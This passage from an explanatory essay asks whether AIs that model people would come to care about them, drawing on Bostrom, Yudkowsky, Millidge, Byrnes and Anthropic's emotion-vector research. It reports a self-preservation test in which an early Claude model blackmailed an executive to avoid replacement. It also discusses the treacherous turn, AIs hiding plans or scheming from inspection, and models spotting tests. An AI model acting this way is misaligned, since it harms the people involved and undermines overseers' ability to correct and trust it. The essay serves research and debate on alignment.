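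The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom *Superintelligence 12* quotes, objects that such stories project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He says that being clever is not the same as wanting something, so there is no reason to expect clever machines to want to dominate anyone. But this premise is very close to the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's argument requires goals that are never quite finished, not a wish to dominate. A commenter on the guide doubted that a machine would have such goals, because people usually settle for what is good enough and a sensibly designed machine would do the same.

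Yudkowsky replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that companies won't stop at an easygoing AI, since a more tenacious one can solve harder problems and earn more money. The chess program Stockfish plays for every pawn without any passion, and a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two would be no simpler to build. This is a convincing argument that AIs would be tenacious, but a tenacious AI could still have limited goals, just as Stockfish pursues nothing beyond the game. To argue that an AI's goals wouldn't all be limited, Yudkowsky adds that training would probably give it many, and that a single open-ended one would be enough for it always to have a use for a little more energy. This argument depends on nobody finding a way to train limits into all of an AI's goals.

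### Why an indifferent AI may be kind for a time

An indifferent agent treats people well for as long as it pays to do so. Let *b* be what it gains from their cooperation and *c* what it would gain by taking their resources. Let *p* be the chance that they would manage to punish it for this, and *L* what the punishment would cost it. The agent then cooperates as long as:

*b* + *pL* > *c*

Suppose the manager's approvals let the warehouse handle 6 more pallets a week, and her office takes up floor space that could handle another 4. The AI leaves her alone because her approvals add more than the space would. Then it finds a contractor who makes her approvals worthless, and *b* falls to 0. If there is still a 10% chance that the company would punish the AI for forcing her out, and the punishment would lose it 100 pallets a week, *pL* is 10 and the AI stays polite. Once that chance falls below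 4%, the expected loss is less than the 4 pallets it would gain, and the AI takes the office.

The AI's calculation leaves out her welfare, yet until that point it may treat her just as a caring AI would. Bostrom argues the same about the machine that calculates pi. If it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by cooperating, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". An AI that foresaw such a moment would also have reason to hide its plans until nobody could resist, and Bostrom calls the eventual change a *treacherous turn*. One would therefore expect an AI that still depends on people to behave well whether or not it cares about them, so its good behaviour neither supports nor refutes this view.

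Some people hope that trade would keep *b* high. According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently. Yudkowsky points out that the principle applies only if both sides go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that someone's work is worth more than the land or sunlight they use. After cars arrived, for example, it was not always profitable to buy a horse enough hay to live on.

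An AI might have a better reason to bind itself to its promises if it needs people's trust. Bostrom notes that an agent may miss out on good deals if others can't rely on it. It might then have an instrumental reason to make keeping its promises a final goal, and to let others verify that it has done so. An indifferent AI could become reliably honest while it still needed people, and remain so afterwards. But it could keep its promises without caring about people, and it would lose its reason to adopt this goal if they couldn't inspect its goals, because a convincing pretence would win it the same deals.

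### Whether slight concern would be enough

If people lose all power over an AI, *b* and *pL* both fall to zero, and only concern can stop it from taking what they have. It might not need much. The Earth catches a share of the Sun's light equal to the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as its orbit:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

where *r* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors and could leave a gap for the Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault won't hand it over merely because he would hardly miss it, but Yudkowsky grants that he could easily spend $77 on something he wanted.

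Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in an exchange with Soares that AIs may well be at least somewhat nice to people, as people are somewhat nice to animals. That might be enough for them to spare humanity if doing so takes few resources.

Whether an AI that cared slightly about people would give them a small share of resources depends on its other goals. Suppose it gives people's welfare a weight of *w* and everything else a weight of 1 − *w*. If the value of each rises with the logarithm of the resources used for it, so that each extra unit adds less than the last, the best division gives people the share *w*. If the resource were the Sun's entire output, a weight of one billionth would give people about twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But if every unit adds as much value as the last, the AI should use everything for whichever has the larger weight, and people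 would get nothing because their weight is smaller.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a different answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up millions of preferences from its surroundings, including one for "free people getting what they want". They expect its other preferences to distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might remove parasites that cause agony if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might want to edit them. The AI could also interpret the preference in many ways, such as by granting every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, holding people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or counting nearly all animals as people and building a paradise for nematodes.

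The emphasis has shifted since 2009, when Yudkowsky argued that nothing like concern need arise at all. The 2025 material accepts that AIs often behave well already and may acquire some humanlike drives, but denies that this makes them nearly safe. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* makes a similar argument by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people regularly trade off spreading their genes against other things they want. If an AI valued goodness only as people value spreading their genes, the future would not be particularly good.

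In several of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, people survive in a bad or strange world, so the examples count more against a good future than against survival. Yudkowsky and Soares offer them only as illustrations, and think even a small reserve for humans is unlikely because AIs will probably be so strange. This argument has the same gap as Soares's earlier essay, since nobody has shown how strange trained minds tend to be. Christiano's comparison with animals doesn't settle that question either. If people are kind to animals because of the sympathy they evolved for one another, the comparison assumes that machines will have something similar. That kindness also hasn't stopped people from driving species extinct.

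### Building systems that model people as little as possible

If understanding people doesn't make an AI care about them, developers could try to build AIs that don't understand people. Kumar, who worked at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, who worked at MIRI, called for more research on building AIs without models of people in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. If it has no model of people, a design that looks good to human inspectors probably is good. If it can predict what inspectors will approve, it may have found a bad design that looks good. They compare this AI to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence that he knows the material.

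They also argue that mistakes in an AI's design could do more damage if the AI knows a lot about people. Such an AI is already close to one that manipulates them, so a small error might turn it into one. In their extreme example, a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong and the AI pursues the opposite of its intended goal. This is much more dangerous if the intended goal was to satisfy human preferences than if it was to solve puzzles. The AI would then be hostile in the strict sense, because its final goal would be to frustrate people's preferences. An AI that didn't know what people want could hardly fail in this way.

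Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their case decisive. Uses for an AI that knows nothing about people are hard to find, because someone has to restate every task without reference to them. A transit system is for passengers, and even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. An AI may also learn about people from being supervised by them, so keeping it ignorant could mean giving up some oversight. The *Overcooked* experiments give mixed evidence on whether such ignorance is practical. Jha and colleagues' agents could work with people without having learned from them, but Zhang and colleagues' agent became somewhat able to predict human movements without ever training with people.

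Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. Developers of language models have used human data. Knowledge of what people believe, want and fall for helps a model predict human writing, and training in a computer-generated world is meant to keep that knowledge out. That approach is still an option for AIs that do narrower work, such as proving theorems, if developers can train them without human text.

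## The view that modelling other minds brings concern with it

Yudkowsky's paperclip maker understands people and feels nothing for them. Others think such a mind is either impossible or unlikely to arise from the way minds actually learn. The philosopher David Pearce argues that a mind that doesn't care about suffering hasn't fully understood it. Millidge argues that an agent learning what is good for itself will tend to value the same things when they happen to others. The newest argument is that language models have to represent emotions to predict what people write, and may use the same representations when they act.

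### Whether understanding suffering includes caring about it

Pearce made his argument in 2013, in a long exchange with Yudkowsky and others on the forum LessWrong. He objected to an example of rational choice in which a woman picks the hamburger she prefers. Pearce called her irrational because she ignores the cow's much stronger preference. He regards each person's sense of being the centre of the universe as an illusion that a fully rational mind would overcome by giving weight to every point of view.

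He accepted that a machine without experiences might pursue paperclips. But he thought that a superintelligence with a complete understanding of the world would also know what pain feels like, much as knowing what it is like to be a bat goes beyond knowing how bats behave. He thought this knowledge would make it change its goals. In his view, anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. The argument depends on two premises: that full understanding of suffering includes knowing how it feels, and that whoever knows how it feels will want to prevent it.

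Yudkowsky rejects the first premise for the kind of understanding that makes a mind powerful. Such knowledge narrows down what the world could be like, which lets an agent predict and control it. A paperclip maker could work out how someone's brain represents happiness, how hard she would work for it, and even why she would write essays about how it can't be described. Nothing she did would then surprise it. One can still say that it lacks knowledge because it has never been happy, but in that sense people also don't know what it is like to want paperclips above everything else, since anyone who did would be making paperclips.

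He also explains why Pearce's second premise seems obvious. He says a feeling of pleasure consists partly of an instruction to one's own brain to seek more of it. When people imagine a machine that truly knows pleasure, they include that instruction, so they imagine the machine wanting pleasure. Pearce's own observation that drugs can cause bliss without desire, or desire without pleasure, supports this reply. If a feeling and its usual motive can occur separately inside one brain, then knowing how another person feels may not supply a motive either.

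Pearce granted that psychopaths, the obvious counterexample, can often predict people very well and know that their victims suffer. He thought they lacked the ability to represent someone else's experience as though it were their own. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else being touched. Pearce argued that a person who shared every feeling in this way couldn't wantonly harm anyone, because it would be like harming himself. That may be true, but it doesn't show that a mind must share feelings to know what others feel, since a torturer who was once tortured can know what torture feels like and still inflict it.

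Another participant made a better argument for Pearce's side, suggesting that a sufficiently exact simulation of a person in pain would itself be in pain. If so, part of the paperclip maker would suffer. Yudkowsky thought this quite likely, but noted that a simplified model can give the same predictions without copying the process that produces them. However, suffering inside a simulation affects the machine's plans only if the simulation is connected to whatever chooses them. If the warehouse AI ran a simulation of the manager that felt her dread, both the manager and the simulation would be in distress, but the AI would still send the same requests.

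Even if Pearce is right, the result might not be good for people as they are now. He said he couldn't rule out that such a superintelligence would convert humans into something optimised for bliss. He also thought evolution made people self-centred because accurate and impartial knowledge of others' feelings puts an organism at a disadvantage. Training that rewards an AI for its own score could easily make it self-centred too.

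### How an agent might come to value what happens to others

Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) proposes that empathy comes from mistakes in learning which situations are rewarding. Animals, and most AIs that act in a complicated world, have to learn this from experience. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a perfect planner, doesn't have to, because it can look up how good any situation is by its own standards. Millidge agrees that AIXI would have an excellent theory of mind and no empathy, so the paper doesn't claim that understanding others is enough for empathy.

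In his account, the brain builds a detailed model of the world by predicting what it will see, hear and feel. It also has a few simple reward signals, such as those for food and pain. A *learned reward model* connects the two by estimating how rewarding a situation will be, including situations the animal has only imagined while planning. The animal can't experience every situation in advance, so the reward model has to generalise from similar ones. A good model of the world will represent "I am in pain" and "you are in pain" in similar ways, because both involve pain. Storing every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others, would take about twice the space and data. The reward model may therefore treat another's pain as a little like the animal's own.

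For example, three numbers could describe each event. The first is 1 if the event involves a hug, the second if it involves the agent itself, and the third if it involves another person. Each is otherwise 0.

| Event | Hug | Self | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I get a hug | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone else gets a hug | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The reward model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present:

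predicted reward = *w*₁ × hug + *w*₂ × self + *w*₃ × other

So far, the agent has only been hugged itself, and each hug gave it a reward of 1. Any weights with *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 fit this experience. A learner that starts with all its weights at zero and adjusts them in small steps ends up with the fitting weights that have the smallest sum of squares, which are (1/2, 1/2, 0). It has divided the credit equally between the hug and the fact that it was the one hugged. For someone else's hug, it predicts a reward of 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. If it acted on this prediction, it would give up a hug of its own so that three other people could each have one, since 3 × 1/2 is more than 1.

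Nobody gave this agent a reason to value other people's hugs. If its motives worked this way, it would have something close to concern, because it would help others even when it gained nothing else. But it would help them get what it likes itself, so it would value a hug even for someone who hates being touched.

Millidge predicts from his account that empathy should be a matter of degree and stronger towards those who resemble the agent. This fits the finding that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. He also expects empathy to be common among mammals, since their brains share this design. Rats that watch another rat receive painful shocks become more sensitive to pain, and rats will not pull a lever for food if doing so shocks another rat. In a brain-imaging study of Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian-Arab adolescents, both groups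 first responded to the suffering of both sides, then suppressed the response to the other side.

This evidence is compatible with Millidge's account, but an inborn social drive would explain it just as well. The findings on adolescents are consistent with a drive that experience can redirect, and rats may have inherited such a drive. Evidence for Millidge's account in particular would have to show that empathy appears and lasts in a learner without one.

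### What happens when the agent learns more

Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that concern arising from modelling other minds would not last, because a learner would come to distinguish its own experiences from other people's. A child who likes tofu may look forward to trying feta because the two look alike, but after the first bite the child will judge feta by how it tastes. The difference between eating tofu yourself and a friend eating it is at least as easy to learn, because you taste it and become less hungry only when you eat it yourself.

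In the hug example, the agent eventually sees someone else get a hug and receives no reward. It had predicted a reward of 1/2, so it adjusts its weights. The smallest weights that fit both events are (1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The agent now correctly predicts 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 for its own hug and 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 for someone else's, so it no longer has any reason to give up a hug for others.

The hug itself still has a positive weight, but the negative weight on "other" cancels it. This matches Byrnes's concession that thinking about your own happiness and thinking about someone else's will always involve some of the same neurons, because both thoughts are about happiness. He thinks that people can therefore imagine others' feelings without any special machinery, and that evolution may have used the overlap to build social instincts. But he argues that the overlap alone doesn't create a lasting motive. A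 baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but would then learn not to.

Adults do have empathy, so if Byrnes is right, something must stop the correction in people. The reward model might be unable to distinguish hugs the person receives from hugs others receive. If it had seen equal numbers of both, it would predict 1/2 for each, and more experience wouldn't change this. But it would then underrate the hugs the person receives, and Byrnes doubts that a brain could keep this information from its reward model anyway.

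A preference for small weights could also preserve some of the spillover. Suppose the agent minimises the sum of its squared errors plus the sum of its squared weights. After one hug of its own and one of someone else's, it predicts 5/8 for its own and 1/8 for the other person's. After ten of each, its prediction for the other person's hug falls to about 0.03. The preference can slow the correction, but it can't preserve empathy over a lifetime of evidence.

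Many adults still cringe when they see someone punched in the stomach, although they are in no danger themselves. Byrnes points out that if a flash in the corner of your eye means a 2% chance of being hit, it is worth tensing up every time, even though you will usually not be hit. A brain should therefore be slow to unlearn false alarms that do little harm. This could preserve a flinch at another person's pain. It is less likely to preserve a willingness to give up food or money for them, because those sacrifices are a greater loss and the brain devotes far more neurons to judging whether a plan is good than to deciding when to cringe.

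The correction would also stop if other people's welfare did predict one's own. If one hug in five led to a hug in return, 1/5 would be the right prediction. A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that this is true for young animals in very social species, and that they may learn kindness from it. Byrnes replied that this is only kindness for a purpose, and that people drop habits once the purpose is gone. As a child he learned not to drive a car, and he started driving as soon as he was old enough. Another commenter, Matthew Barnett, thought that people turn useful rules into moral principles, which then survive a change in circumstances. But people don't do this with every useful rule. It is nearly always sensible to wear shoes that fit, and nobody thinks it immoral not to. Byrnes infers that an inborn drive makes people take pride in following the norms of those they admire. To explain shared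 feeling, he guesses that the brain detects when it is imagining another person's state and withholds the error signal.

Millidge partly agreed in the comments on his essay. He accepted that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect, and said that people lose a good deal of empathy with age and experience. He suggested that the brain takes the initial signal and attaches a positive or negative reward to it, depending on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy. For AI, he hoped that the spillover would give designers a "natural hook" that they could strengthen through training. This is a much weaker claim than that modelling others brings concern with it, since designers would have to strengthen the effect themselves.

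Two other objections apply even to an agent that never unlearns the spillover. One commenter noted that if I model your love of chocolate with my own machinery, I am more likely to end up wanting chocolate for myself than wanting you to have it, and we would then compete for it. Another said that he likes hamburgers, so he avoids seeing how the meat is made because it would put him off. Similarly, an agent that finds other people's pain unpleasant can help them, but it can also stop thinking about them, which is easier when they have no power over it.

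### Emotion concepts in a language model

Modelling people could also shape a language model's goals through pretraining, even though the model isn't hugged and doesn't learn what is rewarding by tasting food. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing frustration helps a network predict text. Developers then train the network to write as one particular character, the assistant. They can't specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the network may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. If it does, the representations it uses to predict people also help determine how the assistant acts.

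Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character feels that emotion, which comes to about 205,000 stories. They then ran the stories back through the network and recorded its internal activity, starting from the fiftieth word or piece of a word, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion *e*, they calculated:

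*v*(*e*) = average activity in stories about *e* − average activity across all the emotions

The researchers removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text to reduce the influence of things unrelated to emotion. The result is a direction in the network's activity, which they call an *emotion vector*. Researchers can measure how strongly the activity points in that direction at any moment. They can also add some of the vector while the model runs, which they call *steering*, and see what changes.

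The vectors respond to what a text means, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user says that he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose. With 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector was more active than with 1,000, even while the model was still reading the cheerful message. The user isn't terrified, so the model isn't copying his feeling. Its activity reflects a danger to him that he hasn't noticed, which is closer to a worried friend's response than to emotional contagion.

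Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the model's preferences by having it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. They gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to score higher (*r* = 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to score lower (*r* = −0.74). The researchers then steered the model by adding vectors as it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's original correlation with preference predicted the effect of adding it (*r* = 0.85). This is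 good evidence that the vectors help to cause the model's stated preferences. But the choices were hypothetical and the model didn't have to give anything up, so they don't show how much it would sacrifice for anyone.

The experiment that bears most directly on empathy used eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a suitable reply would express. In one, a user is sure that weeks of chest pain are nothing to worry about. In another, the user's boss has fired him after fifteen years. Sofroniew and colleagues found only a weak correlation (*r* = 0.11) between the vectors' activity at the end of the user's message and their activity just before the reply. The activity just before the reply predicted the reply's emotional content better (*r* = 0.87) than the activity at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59). The model thus uses one set of emotion concepts for both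 parties but distinguishes the user's emotion from that of its reply. Similarly, in the hug example after the correction, the agent still uses the same concept of a hug for itself and others but no longer confuses the two.

The weak correlation is evidence against affective empathy. The results fit compassion better, because the "loving" vector became more active before the reply in all eight cases. But one of those users was complaining about a boring report on sales figures, and another had just learned that 3,000-year-old honey is still edible. Because the increase occurred whether or not the user needed help, it could just reflect the warm tone in which the assistant has learned to answer everybody.

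Warmth can also make the model less helpful. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust notes that activating the patterns for "happy", "loving" and "calm" led the model to agree with false statements. If the "loving" pattern represented concern, activating it should make the model more willing to correct a user who is wrong about his chest pain.

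### What steering did to blackmail

A shorter account of the same research, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test from earlier research that gives the model a reason to harm someone. The model, acting as an email assistant at a fictional company, learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely behaves this way.

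Other emotions had less predictable effects. Adding a moderate amount of the "angry" vector made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* describes a similar effect in Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model from Google, which chose blackmail about two-thirds of the time on one prompt. Steering along a direction that contrasts "desperate" with "calm" could make blackmail more or less common, but the direction that most obviously tracked the decision to blackmail was hard to use to control it.

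The "desperate" vector first became active when Claude read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. It became active again as Claude considered its own situation and decided to blackmail him. In Millidge's account, representing both with the same vector should have made the executive's distress count against the plan, but it didn't protect him. Claude's own desperation, rather than the executive's, seems to have influenced the decision.

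The steering results show that the model uses emotion concepts for more than predicting other people. If prediction were their only use, adding "desperate" might change the model's predictions about the executive, but there would be no obvious reason for it to change the assistant's own willingness to threaten him. Yudkowsky's picture of a sealed-off model of people therefore doesn't describe this system well. But a representation can influence behaviour without being concern for anyone, and in these experiments desperation and hostility influenced behaviour just as bliss did.

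The vectors may also represent something other than emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method can't separate an emotion from the situations that usually go with it. For example, stories about desperate people tend to be about people with little time and few options, so a vector made from them might represent "there is no acceptable way out". Adding it would then change how the model represents its situation, with no emotion involved. Similarly, the "loving" vector might represent "someone has confided in me and expects a kind answer". Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories may have affected their vectors to some extent. If the vectors do represent situations, the steering results would still hold, but they would tell us less about whether the model has anything like compassion.

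*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with emotion in animals and finds only partial support for calling these states functional emotions. Fear changes what an animal attends to, how quickly it decides and what it wants. Claude's emotion vectors change its output, but nobody has shown a comparable reorganisation. The vectors also mostly encode the emotion relevant to the current text, so when Claude writes a story, they follow the character's feelings for a while. That doesn't rule out a lasting attitude towards a user, because a language model can draw on everything earlier in the conversation. But showing that Claude has concern for someone would require finding a motive that stays directed at that person's welfare across situations.

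### Whether a trained caring character amounts to concern

Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude that it hopes the model has "warmth and care" for the people it deals with. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, a 2026 essay, describes the method for achieving this as selecting a kind character from the many that a model learned in pretraining, then reinforcing it. The essay says this has worked quite well so far but expresses doubt that it will work in more powerful systems. It argues that human empathy comes from evolution among relatives and from brains so alike that they mirror one another's feelings, and that a language model's behavior has neither of these origins. According to the essay, the most natural description of the model's goal would be to work out which character people want and play it.

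In the comments, the essay's writer imagines that your mother is dying and an actor spends a week learning to imitate your grief until nobody can tell you apart. When a doctor offers to cure her for $100,000, you hand over everything you have, but the actor refuses because he was only paid to follow you around. An AI might likewise behave like a caring person until caring required a large sacrifice. The essay suggests testing for this with a case where the only way to help someone looks to them like harm, and they will never learn the reason, as when an owner takes a pet to the vet. An agent that cares would still help, but one whose training rewarded it for appearing to care would have no reason to.

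A commenter who works on this kind of training replied that the actor is a bad comparison, because an actor has a life and interests apart from the role. A network that has only been through pretraining has no such interests, so when it produces the words of an internet troll, there is no kindly person behind them. A network that learns to predict people in detail also copies much of their psychology, and character traits tend to generalise widely. In some experiments, training a model to behave badly in one narrow way made it behave badly in many others, so good character might spread in the same way.

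This is a good reply for a model that has only learned to imitate. Byrnes's correction doesn't apply to such a model either. The hug agent unlearns its interest in others because their hugs bring it no reward, but pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, whether or not the character it is predicting cares about anyone. Reinforcement learning can weaken concern, however. Suppose developers train the warehouse AI further and score it only on pallets. Whenever it holds back a request for the manager's sake, it scores lower, so training weakens whatever made it hold back. If they reward considerate behaviour as well, they may preserve the behaviour without the concern. The essay mentions the large amount of training on mathematics, programming and long tasks, and this seems a stronger reason for doubt than the model's lack of relatives.

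The argument from origins is weaker. One commenter replied that hunter-gatherer bands had 50 to 100 members, most of them only distantly related, so kinship can't fully explain human kindness. The writer thought that cooperation had begun among kin and spread from there. Either way, concern doesn't have to come from genes or a similar brain. If a machine's kindness has a different origin from ours, we have a reason to test it in new situations, but we can't predict the results from that alone. Human origins don't guarantee kindness either. Another commenter noted that plenty of people seem nice, but nobody knows what they would do with unlimited power.

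The writer considers the decisive case untestable, since nobody can give an AI control of the world to see what it does. A commenter answered that it would be a strange coincidence if caring characters held up until the exact point at which an AI could take over. If they are going to fail, they should show earlier signs, for example in an elaborate video game where an agent has great power but can do no real damage. The writer agreed that some divergence would probably appear sooner. But current models often detect when they are being tested, and a test that offers them unusual power is especially easy to recognise. An AI that was only playing a caring character would then have a strong reason to keep playing it.

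## The view that concern must be built in as something like feeling

People who hold the third view agree that an AI could learn to predict people without coming to care about them, so they conclude that designers must build the caring in. They often compare an AI that has only cognitive empathy to a sociopath, someone who can tell what others feel but isn't moved by it, though this may not be a fair picture of people with psychopathic traits.

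The psychological basis for this view is what Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, calls the empathy-altruism hypothesis. He claims that feeling sympathy, compassion or tenderness for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. The feeling doesn't have to match the other person's. A nurse can feel tender towards a patient who feels only fear. A machine would therefore need some internal state that responds to another person's welfare and moves the machine to improve it. Byrnes, who has developed this view in most detail for AI, looks for that state in the reward signals that train an agent. His proposal doesn't depend on whether the machine consciously feels anything.

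### Why an outcome-seeking AI would treat people as mechanisms

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes starts from what a superintelligence could do, such as founding and running companies for years without help, or inventing new sciences. An AI that acted at random would never manage this, so something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes argues that only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI wants certain outcomes and searches for actions that bring them about, which he calls consequentialism, or it imitates people who already know what to do.

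An AI of the first kind judges every action by the same test. The warehouse AI could oil the conveyor, reword a request, or frighten the manager with an invented accident report, and it would compare all three by how many pallets they move, without treating the manager differently from the conveyor. Most people find it strange and disturbing to exploit a person as one would exploit a car engine. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, another of Byrnes's essays, lists this among the human intuitions he doesn't expect such an AI to share.

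Byrnes thinks a powerful search would distort considerate aims that designers added to the AI's score. "It's good if the human is happy" would become a reason to make her happiness as certain as possible, by drugging her if necessary. "It's bad to lie" would become "it's bad to get caught lying". As in the example of the manager's office, a bigger penalty for lying keeps the AI honest only until it thinks of a lie unlikely enough to be discovered.

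Byrnes says that anyone who built reinforcement learning agents in the 2010s will have seen this kind of ruthless behaviour. He doesn't object to it in a system that plays chess or designs chips, but he worries about systems that act freely among people, and he says nobody knows how to make those reliably non-ruthless.

### Why imitation protects only partly

Language models get much of their ability by imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. Byrnes thinks this protects against ruthlessness in the models only as long as imitation remains the main source of their ability.

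Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of AIs sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Over a similar period, humans invented science, technology and industry without examples to copy. To do the same, the AIs would have to keep changing their own networks, because no human text explains sciences that don't exist yet. They would also need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, Byrnes expects their errors would build up until the process broke down. If they instead kept whatever worked, they would be learning from outcomes. Over time, human writing would account for less and less of what they knew, and he expects their niceness would fade too.

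In February 2026, he thought that language models couldn't do this and that superintelligence would come from a different design. But he argues that the danger is the same if he is wrong, because a language model could only get that far by learning from outcomes. His conclusion therefore depends on his claim that learning from outcomes would eventually overwhelm everything else, rather than on his low estimate of what language models can invent.

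### Whether outcomes would crowd out character

One reader disputed that claim, arguing that developers could keep training an AI's character for as long as it goes on learning. If a tenth of all new training were about character, that share would still be a tenth after a thousand years, while the share from pretraining would have shrunk to almost nothing. The reader added that people interpret experience through the values they already have. Someone who reaches a goal and then sees that doing so hurt a friend may count the result as a failure and learn not to repeat it. An AI could similarly check its conduct against its existing character. The reader thought this was more than 50% likely to produce nice AIs, but was less confident about superintelligence.

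Keeping a fixed share of character training wouldn't be enough if it preserved considerate behaviour without the concern, as reinforcement learning might. Self-checking is more promising, because an AI that sincerely applies its own values has no one to deceive. But those values must be good at the start and survive the early stages of learning.

Another reader argued that pretending to care is a poor strategy. People are good at reading one another, keeping up two stories takes effort, and someone who exploited friends whenever it was safe would have few close friends. Developers can watch an AI much more closely than friends watch each other, because they can record everything it does, inspect its network and test it in invented situations. If similar pressures made most humans non-sociopathic, they might do the same for AIs.

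Byrnes replied that keeping track of two stories is easy. People switch readily between talking about a television series' plot and talking about its actors. Lying tires most people because it upsets them, but it doesn't upset a sociopath. He added that a smart AI could work out when it was being tested. If developers found scheming by inspecting its network, retraining from scratch would probably produce the same scheming, and training the AI to pass the inspection would teach it to hide its thoughts.

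Byrnes also thinks the comparison with evolution confuses two kinds of selection. Evolution shaped the brain's reward function, the part that makes pain bad and food good, and each person then learns from its rewards during their lifetime. AI developers normally write the reward function themselves. If that function counts only pallets, selecting for friendly behaviour can teach an AI when to be friendly, but it doesn't add a reward for the manager's welfare. This is a good reply for ordinary reinforcement learning, but developers could instead search over many reward functions and training methods for one that produces concern, as the reader also suggested. Byrnes doesn't object to that search, but says that finding such a method is the problem nobody has solved.

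Several readers pointed out that humans also pursue outcomes, and most humans aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and considers this the main reason to think the problem can be solved. He imagines an elderly woman alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard, where nobody will ever know what she does. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her place would try to comfort the daughter, rather than do the dishes or hurt her out of curiosity. If he is right, a mind that makes plans can also feel concern, and that concern doesn't always depend on being observed.

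He has also said he would "definitely feel confused" if a company skipped pretraining, trained an AI entirely by reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and got something non-psychopathic. He would probably also be confused if a language model stayed non-psychopathic after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any human language.

### Two rewards that might make people kind

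Byrnes bases his proposed remedy on his account of the human brain. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that genes specify in detail. The second part contains the innate drives, which reward eating when hungry and punish injury. He thinks it also contains a circuit that rewards or punishes people according to how others seem to feel. He sorts this circuit's effects into four kinds.

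| How one sees the other person | The other person isn't thinking about one | The other person is thinking about one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a friend | Sympathy Reward: pleasure when they are happy, displeasure when they suffer | Approval Reward: pleasure when they think well of one, displeasure when they think badly |
| As an enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure when they suffer | Provocation Reward: a wish to pick fights with them |

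The strength of the reward also depends on how important the other person seems. A rough formula for Sympathy Reward and Schadenfreude Reward, based on Byrnes's description, would be:

reward = *f* × *m* × *h*

where *f* is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, *m* is how important the person seems, and *h* is how happy or unhappy they seem. If a friend's misery is −4 and *m* is 0.5, the reward is 1 × 0.5 × (−4) = −2. If the same person becomes an enemy and *f* changes to −1, the reward is +2.

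Sympathy Reward differs from the accidental empathy in Millidge's account because further learning won't remove it. In the earlier example, the agent expected a reward from other people's hugs, received none and corrected its mistake. Suppose its designers give it a real reward of 0.3 whenever someone else gets a hug. With enough experience, it will correctly predict a reward of 1 for its own hug and 0.3 for another person's. It will then give up its own hug so that four other people can each get one, because 4 × 0.3 is more than 1.

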